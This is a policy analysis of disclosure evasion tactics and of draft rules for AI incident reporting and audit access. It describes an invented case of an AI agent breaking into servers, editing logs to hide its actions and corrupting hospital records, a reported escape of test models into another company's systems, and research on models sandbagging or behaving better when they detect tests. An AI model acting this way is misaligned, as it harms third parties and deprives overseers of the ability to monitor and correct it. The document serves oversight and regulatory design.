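Data brokers, government agencies, banks and carmakers are subject to very different laws, but they weakened their obligations with the same few tactics. A dash in the table means no one reported the tactic in that case.

| Case | Delay | Identity demand | Rate limit | Partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California data brokers | 43% never answered access requests | Forbidden checks on opt-outs | – | Suspected, not proved |
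| Companies under the GDPR | Some late replies | Common, often justified | – | The main problem |
| US federal agencies | 339,671 overdue requests | – | 500 pages a month at the FBI | Full release in under 10% of cases |
| Spartan Capital | Up to nine months | – | – | Empty folders, a file without its password |
| Deutsche Bank | Over two years for recordings | – | – | A withheld report |
| X | Over a month for some replies | Narrow tests of who qualified | A million posts a month, 200 seconds per report | 42–48% of sampled advertisements missing |
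| Tesla | Months late | – | – | Crash narratives hidden from the public |
| Cruise | – | – | – | The dragging left out |

Respondents used identity demands and rate limits only against members of the public. A regulator does not have to prove who it is and can usually demand a whole file at once, so a firm that wants to resist a regulator has to rely on delay and partial answers, which appear in nearly every row.

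Only X used all four. It decided who qualified for its data, wrote the terms of use and ran the official tools for accessing the data, so it could add friction at every stage.

These cases became public because something went wrong. The table therefore cannot show how common each tactic is among respondents in general.

### Which friction was deliberate

Of the three tests for intent, searching for internal statements of purpose turned up little. The clearest examples were the health official's boast about making emails disappear and Cruise's admission that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. Comparing waiting times for similar requests worked in Canada, but the necessary figures are not public for any of these eight cases. The remaining test is whether an organization suddenly speeds up when threatened. Spartan, Ford and X all did, but this is better evidence that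 they could act quickly than that they had delayed on purpose.

In several cases, a better clue was whether the friction saved the respondent any work, since a short-staffed office has no reason to add steps.

By that standard, X's 200-second wait is the best-supported example of deliberate friction. The Energy Department also deliberately set conditions for keeping a request open, though it may sincerely have wanted to close only abandoned requests. Facebook openly refused to give Max Schrems his full file. Cruise's false report was also deliberate, but it was deception rather than friction.

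A lack of capacity best explains most of the federal backlog, given the staff cuts, and Deutsche Bank's late recordings, given its poor systems.

The other cases are undecided. They include the brokers' silence, Spartan's late answers, Tesla's late reports, X's rejections of researchers, and the records that Amazon and Apple left out in 2018. Ready-made software may account for some of the brokers' checks. Van Kempen and colleagues found that some brokers accepted opt-outs without any check, but their OneTrust forms then made people verify their email addresses before they could read the answer. A company that wanted to block opt-outs would more likely have required the check before accepting the request.

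Regulators could act on several of these undecided cases anyway, because they did not have to prove intent.

### Who asks and who answers

A requester who can compel an answer usually gets one in the end. FINRA eventually got everything Spartan could produce, while data brokers often ignored requests from Californians, who can generally only complain to a state agency.

But the right to sue may explain less of this than it seems to. In earlier studies listed by Van Kempen and colleagues, 81% of smartphone apps answered access requests under the same California law. In Europe, where people can sue, only 58% of online tracking services did, about the same share as the California brokers. The studies used different methods, but the pattern is plausible because an app may lose a user by ignoring her, whereas brokers and trackers seldom deal with the people whose data they hold.

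A right to sue is also worth little to someone who cannot afford a lawyer. *Bigger Stick, Better Compliance?* (Cuillier, 2019) compared 7,125 records requests sent to US state agencies through MuckRock, a nonprofit that helps people file them. In states where a judge must make a losing agency pay the requester's legal fees, agencies completed 45% of requests, compared with 39% elsewhere. The higher rate may reflect political culture more than the fee rule. When Cuillier accounted for several factors at once, only a state's location in the central South still predicted compliance.

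Companies and public agencies also gain different things from friction. A broker keeps data it can sell, while an official may avoid a scandal. A fine reduces a company's profits, but taxpayers usually pay when an agency is fined. Understaffing is a better excuse for a records officer, whose budget other people set, than for a company that decides how many people answer its mail.

### When delay pays

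A company that cares only about money will delay when the value of each day of delay times the number of days exceeds the chance of a penalty times its size.

Suppose a company gains $10,000 a day by withholding a report, because a faulty product stays on sale. A 200-day delay is worth $2 million. A 20% chance of a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $200,000, a tenth of what the company gains. At those odds, a fixed fine would have to exceed $10 million to make the delay unprofitable.

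A daily penalty works better because it grows with the delay, so the number of days cancels out of the comparison. The penalty has to exceed the daily value of the delay divided by the chance of paying. Here that is $10,000 divided by 0.2, or $50,000 a day. A penalty above that is enough whether the company delays for 20 days or 2,000, unless the law caps the total, as it does for NHTSA's penalties.

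A late penalty also deters less. At 8% interest, a company can cover a $1 million fine due in five years by setting aside about $680,000 today. If every penalty arrived that late, the daily amount would have to rise from $50,000 to about $73,500 to deter as much.

At the same 20% odds, the $27,874 a day that NHTSA can seek for a single violation would deter only delays worth less than about $5,600 a day. California's penalty for ignoring deletion requests is only $200 a day, but it is a much stronger deterrent because it applies to each request. Its expected cost is $40 per person per day, far more than a broker is likely to earn from one person's file.

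The odds of a penalty matter as much as its size. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces a law that requires many clinical trial sponsors to post their results on a public website, usually within a year. FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the rule.

The law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026) explains that the FDA can fine a sponsor $10,000 a day, but only if the violation continues for more than 30 days after a formal notice. Since 2013 the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings and eight formal notices but had not fined anyone. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that it sent two more noncompliance letters in October. If a sponsor puts the chance of a fine at 1%, a $10,000 daily fine deters only delays worth less than $100 a day.

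The FDA has practical reasons for holding back on fines. In a reply to campaigners who wanted more of them, FDA (2024) explained that its staff must check non-public documents to confirm that the law covers a trial. The agency then has to prove the violation at a hearing, and the sponsor can appeal twice. A smaller penalty that the FDA could impose quickly might deter more violations than a large one it never uses.

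### What the arithmetic leaves out

Many sponsors heeded the FDA's warnings about missing trial results, which they would not have done if they cared only about expected fines. Craven (2021), in *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements*, reports that after 57 such warnings, the median time to submission was 22 days.

Some of these sponsors may have made an honest mistake. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, write that in their experience as lawyers, late reporting usually comes from missed deadlines, staff turnover or confusion about who is responsible. Sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, says companies suppress unfavorable results "far too often". Each explanation could be true of some companies. A letter may be enough for a sponsor that forgot, but one hiding a failed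 trial needs to expect a penalty before it will report.

Concern for its reputation can make a company answer sooner, because a public notice of noncompliance may alarm investors. But if the missing records are more embarrassing than the notice, the company will still prefer to wait. An executive who might personally be barred from the industry has a reason to answer even when delay would profit the firm. Weighing fines against the benefits of delay doesn't describe public agencies well, because the officials who benefit from secrecy seldom pay the fine.

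### What experiments show about reminders

Researchers have tested the effect of reminders by sending similar messages with randomly varied wording. Spáč, Pastarmadzhieva and Zagrapan (2025), in *Freedom of information and the volume of requested data*, asked Slovak municipalities for either a little information or a lot, and cited the records law in half the requests. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project reports that the study covered 800 municipalities.

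Cicatiello and colleagues describe an experiment with 106 Arizona police agencies and their own experiment in Italy, where they asked how many electronic identity cards each town had issued. Reminders can also help when the respondent must report without being asked. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* describes a 2014 trial in which researchers emailed investigators about their duty to post results.

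| Recipients | Change in the message | Outcome counted | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak towns, small request | Cites the law | Reply | 53% | 66% |
| Slovak towns, large request | Cites the law | Reply | 23% | 48% |
| Arizona police agencies | Assertive, not friendly | Reply | 49% | 67% |
| Northern Italian towns | Cites the law, signed by a lawyer, or both | Full answer | 44% | 69–77% |
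| Southern Italian towns | Cites the law, signed by a lawyer, or both | No reply | 16% | 41–48% |
| Clinical trial investigators | Email reminder, compared with none | Results posted within six months | 14% | 24% |

"Before" and "after" here refer to separate groups treated differently at the same time, which makes these results stronger than a comparison of one group over time. Most of the results are consistent with experiments elsewhere. Worthy, John and Vannoni (2016) found in *Better than asking* that formal information requests in England were twice as likely to get a response as informal ones.

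A higher response rate does not always mean better answers. Cicatiello and colleagues cite a Mexican experiment in which more agencies replied over time, but the replies became slower and worse. Their own question about identity cards was deliberately uncontroversial, so a town might respond differently to a request for information it wanted to hide. Even with the successful email reminder, 76% of the trials had no posted results after six months.

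None of these experiments changed the legal deadline or penalty, because researchers cannot assign laws to governments at random. They can only compare places whose laws already differ. Cuillier found no relationship between penalties and compliance, even though some states threaten officials with jail. Experts who reviewed the results suspected that agencies ignore the penalties because states rarely enforce them.

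Requests took an average of 51 days in states with a deadline of one to five days, 60 days in states with no deadline, and 63 days in states with longer deadlines, but these differences could be due to chance. A comparison of more than 100,000 requests in Germany, summarized by the Brechner Freedom of Information Project, found better responses in German states whose laws require agencies to be proactive and helpful. Officials in those states may already have been more cooperative, however.

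### How well the remedies worked

| Remedy | Result so far | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Ford processed blocked opt-outs; X promised changes | Before-and-after, one company at a time |
| Threat of suspension | Spartan finished answering after each notice, then was late again | Before-and-after, repeated five times |
| Central portal | Over 600,000 Californians used DROP, with over 200 reported deletions each on average | Brokers' own reports, not yet checked |
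| Outside audits | X's auditor approved an archive whose API did not work; California's audits start in 2028 | No measured benefit |
| Court-set release schedule | A judge cut one FBI request from 17 years to three | Court order compared with the FBI's planned rate |
| FDA warning letters | Median of 22 days to missing results | Before-and-after |
| Email reminders | Posted results rose from 14% to 24% | Randomized experiment |

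The before-and-after evidence for the FDA's letters probably exaggerates their effect, because some sponsors would have posted their results anyway. In the email experiment, 14% of the trials that got no reminder had results posted within six months. The sponsors the FDA chose to warn may also have differed from the rest.

The evidence from Spartan is stronger because the firm repeatedly produced records just before a suspension was due to begin, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But it shows only that the threat worked on one small broker. Ford's response is likewise little evidence of whether its fine changed other companies' behavior.

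A court-set schedule can greatly help one requester, but a judge who sees only one lawsuit cannot easily tell how much longer other requesters will wait as a result.

A central portal helps people who will never sue. Cicatiello and colleagues propose one for Italy that would strip names from requests, forward the requests to local authorities and track the replies. The authorities could then no longer favor or ignore a request because it came from a lawyer. DROP cannot offer this anonymity because data brokers need people's details to find their records.

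Audits may work better when their findings are public. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* reports that research institutions rapidly improved at posting trial results after the launch of the EU Trials Tracker, which publicly shows whether they have done so. This is also a before-and-after comparison, and campaigners and policymakers were pressing the institutions at the same time, so the tracker may have caused only part of the improvement.

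Regulators could produce better evidence with little extra effort. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. If it had held back a random half of the messages for three months, it could have measured how many more trial results recipients reported because of the reminders.

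## Drafting AI incident-reporting rules

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report dangerous incidents. NHTSA's original crash-reporting order, which predates all four laws, required companies to update their reports of serious crashes on the tenth day, but the three state laws don't require any update.

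### What counts as an incident

The American laws cover the same companies and define a "critical safety incident" in nearly the same words. They apply to any "frontier developer", meaning one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the developer must report four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
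- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

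These definitions leave out a lot. For example, if a thief copies a model's weights, the first item doesn't require the developer to report the theft until someone is hurt.

The EU's AI Act uses a broader definition of "serious incident", which covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report such incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers.

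A real incident from July 2026 is a borderline case under the American definition. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) recounts that while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in-house, the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the AI Office. The paper argues that the EU rules required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

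California's law was also in force by then. Without an injury or catastrophic harm, it would have required a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI and the escape had materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for tests might not have helped OpenAI, because a test of hacking skill is not designed to provoke deception. But OpenAI would have been the first to judge these questions.

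### Deadlines, contents and penalties

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| What starts the clock | "Discovering" the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Code: learning that the model was involved |
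| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Act: "without undue delay"; code: 2 to 15 days |
| First report | Date, why it qualifies, a short statement, whether use was internal | Same as California | Date, why it qualifies, a short statement | Act: "relevant information"; code: also the harm, the chain of events and the response |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional, but the regulator can add duties | Optional | Code: every four weeks, then a final report |
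| Public access to reports | Exempt from records law | Exempt from records law | Exempt from records law | Authorities must protect confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states also require a developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

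The American penalties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model and fail to report an incident without risking a fine under these laws.

New York nearly adopted the weakest of the four triggers. Under the deal described in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), the 72-hour clock would have started only when the developer itself determined that an incident had occurred. In the final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, the clock also starts when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026).

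States may also accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule instead of one made under their own rules. New York would still require a copy, but California and Illinois would not, so officials in those two states might not see the report.

The AI Act's incident-reporting rule for general-purpose models requires reports without "undue delay" but sets no number of days. Specific deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. As published in July 2025, the code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A developer that has not signed can still argue about what "undue delay" means.

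A separate rule, Article 73, covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on it that expressly excludes incidents involving general-purpose models. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that lawmakers have since postponed the main duties for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little to apply to until then.

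### An invented incident

Suppose a large developer uses its own AI agent to maintain its software. On 1 March 2027, the agent breaks into a hosting company's servers and edits its logs to hide what it did. It also corrupts some of the medication records that the servers hold for hospitals in Chicago and Antwerp. Two patients receive the wrong dose and become seriously ill.

On 3 March, the hosting company complains to the developer. An engineer finds the altered logs, tells her manager that the agent was responsible, and shuts it down. On 5 March, the hospitals tell the developer about the patients. The developer refers the matter to a review committee, which determines on 9 April that a critical safety incident has occurred.

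On 12 April, the developer files a notice giving the date of the incident and stating that a model in internal use "acted outside its permissions and contributed to two injuries". The developer says it is investigating. On 19 April, officials ask for the logs and the names of everyone who knew, and give the developer two weeks to reply. It replies on 30 June, 58 days late.

| Law | Due date if the clock starts when staff knew | Due date if it starts with the committee's decision |
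|---|---|---|
| California | 20 March | 24 April |
| New York | 8 March | 12 April |
| Illinois | 8 March | Not available |
| EU code | 8 March | 14 April |

In California, the notice is either 23 days late or 12 days early, depending on what "discovering" means. The developer would argue that it discovered only a fault in March and that the committee discovered the incident. That seems a poor reading, since the company already knew its agent had caused the injuries, but nothing in the act rules it out.

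New York's text has two triggers joined by "or", a determination and a reasonable belief, and the developer could claim that it may choose the later one. A court should reject this claim, because a company will nearly always have grounds for a reasonable belief before it makes a formal determination, and the reasonable-belief trigger would have no effect if the company could ignore it. Illinois has no determination trigger, so the developer there would have to argue that altered logs, a complaint and two poisoned patients did not support a reasonable belief.

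The EU code's earliest deadline here is five days because the agent carried out a cyberattack. The five days run from when the developer became aware that its model was involved, and the engineer was aware of this on 3 March. The company might argue that one engineer's suspicion doesn't count as the company's awareness.

The bare notice is enough in all three states, because their laws require only a "short and plain statement". It omits the edited logs, which are probably the most alarming part of the incident. The developer could still break the law if this omission makes the notice misleading, because all three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, and the developer would say that it was still investigating. The code would require much more, including the chain of events.

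The states exempt the whole report from their public records laws, whether or not it contains secrets, so the developer does not have to claim confidentiality to keep it from the American public. The public will instead get an anonymized yearly summary of incidents. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If only a handful of companies file reports, an anonymized summary may reveal very little.

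The American laws set no deadline for these answers. New York and Illinois require large developers to name a contact person for "receiving inquiries", but don't say how soon anyone must answer. An attorney general could sue or use investigative powers, but either would take time. The new office in New York could fix this without new legislation, because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets it consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information".

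The AI Office can demand information from developers and seek fines if they withhold it or give misleading answers. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent incidents, including how many there had been and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A good first report on each incident would at least have said where the EU was affected.

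### When the clock should start

Tesla could argue that it had no notice of crashes recorded in data that nobody had read. An AI developer could make the same argument about an alert in an unread log. A better clause would count what the company's systems had recorded as well as what its managers had decided:

> The developer must report within 72 hours after anyone working for it, or any of its monitoring systems, first has information that would lead a reasonable person to suspect an incident. If the checks in its published safety framework would have produced that information sooner, the 72 hours start at that earlier time.

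The second sentence covers a developer that should have known about an incident but didn't look for it. California already requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents, so a regulator could compare the checks a company promised with the ones it ran. Because this comparison alone would reward companies that promise little, the regulator would also need to set a minimum list of checks.

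It also creates a deadline that a company may discover only after missing it. If the penalty for the days before discovery were large, an engineer who found a six-month-old incident would have a good reason to hide it. The law could charge a tenth of the normal penalty for the days before any person knew of the incident and the full amount afterward, which would still penalize poor detection but penalize concealment far more.

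### The first report and its supplements

More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian, but neither of the company's first two reports mentioned it. A form that asks only for a short statement lets the company choose where the story ends. The first report should have fixed contents:

The first report must state when the incident began and ended, who first noticed it and when, and the worst harm known to anyone working on it. It must also state what the model did before and after that harm, whether the model is still running, and what the developer has done about the incident. The developer may answer "not yet known" if it gives a date by which it expects to know.

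In the invented case, the developer would have to mention the edited logs, because editing them was part of what the model did. It would also have to give the date of 3 March, which would show that the report was late.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo as allowing a developer to describe the limits of its own knowledge when another company has modified its model. The "not yet known" answer extends this sensible allowance to everyone.

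The American laws let a developer amend a report but don't require it to. Deutsche Bank never explicitly corrected its false claim about BaFin, and an AI developer could likewise leave an outdated report uncorrected.

> The developer must file a supplement 10 and 30 days after the first report was due, then every 30 days until the authority closes the file. The developer must file each supplement even if it has nothing to add, and must correct a material error within 72 hours of finding it.

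Counting from the due date prevents a late first report from postponing later reports. Because developers must file even when there is nothing new, one that has stopped investigating would have to say so in writing. This requirement restores a useful feature of NHTSA's old order, which made companies confirm that they had no crashes to report.

### Extensions, signatures and omissions

The partial-filing term in NHTSA's letter to Tesla would have helped against Spartan Capital, but it needs a final deadline for submitting whatever is still missing.

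> An extension covers only the items it names, and the developer must request it before the deadline. All other items are due on the original date. No extension may exceed 30 days, and no item may be extended more than once.

Under this clause, the developer in the invented case would have had to send the logs on 3 May, even if it needed longer to work out who knew about them. If it still could not produce any required item after 30 days, it would have had to explain why in the log of omissions described below.

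Someone should also have to vouch for each answer. Monchik told FINRA that she had uploaded documents when she had not, and Deutsche Bank sent the FCA a formal statement that its drafter knew was false. The bank's example suggests that a signature is not enough by itself, because a senior manager can sign without asking what is behind the statement. The signer should have to describe the work:

> A senior executive who does not run the product involved must sign each report. The executive must describe who searched for the information and where, and state that the report is complete except for the items in the attached log.

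The log would be a short version of the list of privileged documents that NHTSA demanded from Tesla:

> The log must list everything the developer has withheld from the authority or wants to keep from the public, with a reason for each item. A claim to keep something from the public expires after 60 days unless the authority upholds it.

An expiry date would keep companies from benefiting from a slow review, as Tesla can under NHTSA's order. The states would first have to narrow their records exemptions, which currently cover entire reports. California's legislature justified its exemption by finding that disclosing the reports to the public could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident." This is a good reason to withhold the method an agent used to break into a server, but a weak reason to withhold the fact that two patients were poisoned.

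### Daily penalties

The RAISE Act's threshold for a large developer is $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.37 million a day. The maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, equals about 17 and a half hours of revenue for the smallest company it can apply to. The $3 million maximum for a later violation equals a little over two days of revenue.

The maximum fine also does not grow with the delay. If the developer's late report counts as one violation, the maximum is the same whether the report is one day late or 35. A judge can consider how serious the violation was when setting the fine, but cannot exceed that maximum.

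Suppose a prompt report would have forced the developer to suspend a product that earns a tenth of its revenue, or about $137,000 a day. Waiting 35 days would bring in about $4.8 million. If the company saw a 20% chance of paying the full $1 million, its expected cost would be $200,000, which it would recover in about a day and a half. (Revenue overstates the gain, because the company would save some costs by suspending the product.)

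A daily penalty tied to revenue would fit both small and large companies:

> For each day that a report, supplement or answer is late, the developer owes a quarter of its average daily revenue or $10,000, whichever is more. The authority may impose the penalty after a hearing, and a court may reduce it.

At the threshold, the penalty comes to about $342,000 a day, or $12 million for 35 days. It would deter the delay in this example only if the chance of paying were above 40%. At 20%, it would be too low, so the authority also needs better ways to detect missing reports. The $10,000 minimum would extend the clause to smaller frontier developers.

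New York and Illinois already charge large developers $1,000 for every day they fail to file a disclosure statement, which lists such things as office addresses, owners and contact people. The state can impose this penalty after a hearing, without suing, but the attorney general has to bring a civil action to penalize a developer for failing to report an incident. Applying the quicker procedure to incident reports would probably do more good than raising the maximum fine, given how rarely the FDA imposed its own penalties.

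### Reports from staff and users

A regulator cannot ask about an incident it does not know about. NHTSA can learn of unreported crashes from the police and the press, but AI incidents may be less visible to the public, especially when they happen inside a company.

The three state laws let members of the public report incidents through the same system as developers. But officials "shall" review the developers' reports and only "may" review the others. If the hosting company in the invented case had written to California on 3 March, nobody would have had to read its message. A stricter clause would make the comparison compulsory:

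> The authority must record every report from an employee, user or business customer, compare it with the developer's filings, and question the developer within ten days if it finds no match.

Employees who report incidents also need protection. New laws in California and Illinois forbid developers to punish staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations, but only if those staff are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who found the altered logs might not be covered if she was only maintaining a server. California's general whistleblower law could still protect her, and Illinois amended its general law to cover reports about violations of its new act. New York's act has no whistleblower section. The new protections should cover anyone who works for the developer, including contractors, because the person who first notices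 an incident may have no safety role.

The EU has gone further in creating reporting channels. Mätzler notes that the AI Office now has a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. These companies may be the best source of the three, because they see the model fail in practice and have fewer reasons than its developer to hide the failures.

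### Too many reports, or rushed ones

A rule triggered by suspicion could overwhelm the authority with trivial reports, because developers might report every odd output to be safe, and a few might do so deliberately to hide the serious ones. The American definitions make this unlikely for now, since most of them require a death or an injury. A broader law could adopt NHTSA's monthly reports for minor events and reserve the short deadline for serious ones. The short deadline should also apply to stolen weights and escapes from test environments, even if nobody was hurt, because the next such incident might be worse.

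A 72-hour deadline will also produce mistakes, because engineers may still be working out what the agent did. A wrong first report could lead officials to investigate the wrong cause. The rules should therefore let the developer mark each statement as confirmed or provisional, and should not penalize an honest error that it corrects on time. California's 15 days would give the company longer to check the facts, but the authority would not know about the incident during the days when a warning to other hospitals might help most.

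### Security and secrecy

An incident report that explains how an agent defeated its monitoring could help someone else do the same, and a state agency's file of such reports would be an attractive target for hackers. These risks are a strong objection to sending everything in the first report.

The first report could leave out technical methods and name the person who holds them. Officials could then read that material at the developer's office or on a secure system. Security-based secrecy claims should also be exempt from the 60-day expiry, because an attack method should not be published just because an overworked official failed to decide in time. The developer would still have to list each withheld item, so the exemption would delay publication without hiding that something was missing.

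### Candor and legal exposure

A detailed report is also useful to anyone who wants to sue the developer. The developer's lawyers will want to cut every sentence that sounds like an admission, and its engineers may stop writing things down. Officials could then receive reports on time that lack the information the system was meant to collect.

Some recent measures are meant to reduce this fear. The Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That helps a little, but the facts in a report can be damaging even if it admits no fault.

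The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would go much further. It would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had already published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This is a poor way to encourage incident reports. As the synopsis describes it, the developer would keep the protection whether or not it told anyone about the incident.

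Aviation has a more useful model. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a NASA program, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and operators must report serious accidents separately.

An AI law could divide incidents in the same way. Near misses, where nobody was hurt and no weights left the company, could go into a confidential system that regulators do not use for penalties. Serious incidents would stay under the compulsory rules, but nobody could use the report itself as evidence of fault in a lawsuit. The people who were harmed could still obtain the logs and question the engineers. A false or deliberately incomplete report would lose this protection. Otherwise a company in Cruise's position could protect itself by filing a misleading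 report.

The comparison with aviation calls for some caution because AI incident reports may be harder to anonymize. Thousands of pilots file reports, so it is easy to publish the lessons without identifying anyone. But there are few frontier AI developers, so competitors might guess which one had the incident.

### Whether anyone can read the reports

Longer reports help little if no one at the agency understands them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which usually prepares for disasters such as fires and earthquakes. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, civil society groups and researchers object that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want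 the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

Funding is easier to fix than hiring. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running the states' programs, and California could do the same. But the people who can read an agent's logs can earn far more at the companies they would be examining.

The draft terms would add to the agency's work, particularly the supplements and the duty to follow up outside reports, but they would also make each report quicker to read. An official without technical training can see that a required answer is missing, that a supplement is overdue, or that an engineer noticed the incident 40 days before the company reported it. She could then send the logs for that incident to a specialist, inside or outside the agency, and leave routine filings without further review.

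## Drafting access rules for audits of AI developers

When a regulator doubts an incident report, auditors can check it against the developer's records and models. They can also look for dangers the developer missed. Both tasks depend on audit access, meaning the records, systems, staff and computing power that a developer makes available to an outside examiner. The developer controls all of these, much as X controlled researchers' access to its data, and can restrict any of them without refusing the audit.

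### What an auditor may need

Black-box access, the simplest kind, lets an auditor send a model questions and read its answers. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, including its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Grey-box access gives the auditor some of this internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word.

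*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) argues that evaluators need information about the model and enough time to use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because tests of one product reveal little about the models staff use internally or how managers make safety decisions.

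| Access | What an auditor can check with it | How a developer could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Model queries | Whether the model will help with dangerous tasks | A low cap on queries, or filters that block the auditor's tests |
| Internal test results | Whether the company reported its worst results | A summary or a yes-or-no assurance |
| Logs | What a model did, and when staff knew | Late delivery, or a selection that the company makes |
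| Staff interviews | Whether staff follow the written rules | Few names, short meetings, a manager in the room |
| Model internals | Whether the model hides abilities or behaves differently under test | Eligibility and security conditions that few outsiders can meet |

A cap on queries can hide a danger. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, an auditor limited to 500 runs has only a 39% chance of seeing it, and could honestly report that nothing went wrong. With 3,000 runs, the chance rises to 95%.

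Some problems don't show up in a model's answers. Recent models, for example, sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave better because of it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An auditor who can only send questions cannot run this experiment. Apollo tests models for a living and would benefit from the deeper access it requests, but the result supports its request.

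Different audits need different kinds of access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model's internals it could access. For measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, the number of queries and the auditor's size mattered more than access to internals. Access to internals was decisive for catching a developer that passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to one internal layer helped a lot, and deeper layers added little.

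Goyal and colleagues conclude that a developer and an auditor can sometimes trade one resource for another. Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short audit, but they do not accept that the kinds of access are interchangeable, because some hidden flaws are very hard to find through queries however much an auditor knows about the model. Whether one resource can replace another probably depends on the task. Two of the three tests by Goyal and colleagues used small models built for the experiment, so the trade-offs they measured are a poor guide to the largest systems. A developer allowed to choose the substitution could offer many extra queries instead of access to something it wanted to hide.

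### What outside evaluators received

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, complained about its access to o3 in 2025. In a comment quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2026), it said its tests were "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance by the model) and that it had "limited access to information" it needed to interpret the results.

Outside evaluators also had little time. They had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. That is about a quarter of the 20 business days that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most model evaluations. However, Anthropic released Sonnet 4 before the code was published, and Sonnet 4.5 before the EU could enforce it.

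Charnock and colleagues also mention that OpenAI assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. That is more than evaluators used to get, but METR had to take the assurance on trust. Such assurances can be false, as Deutsche Bank's formal assurance to the FCA was.

The fullest account of access comes from the investigation of OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, none of which asked whether OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had been good enough.

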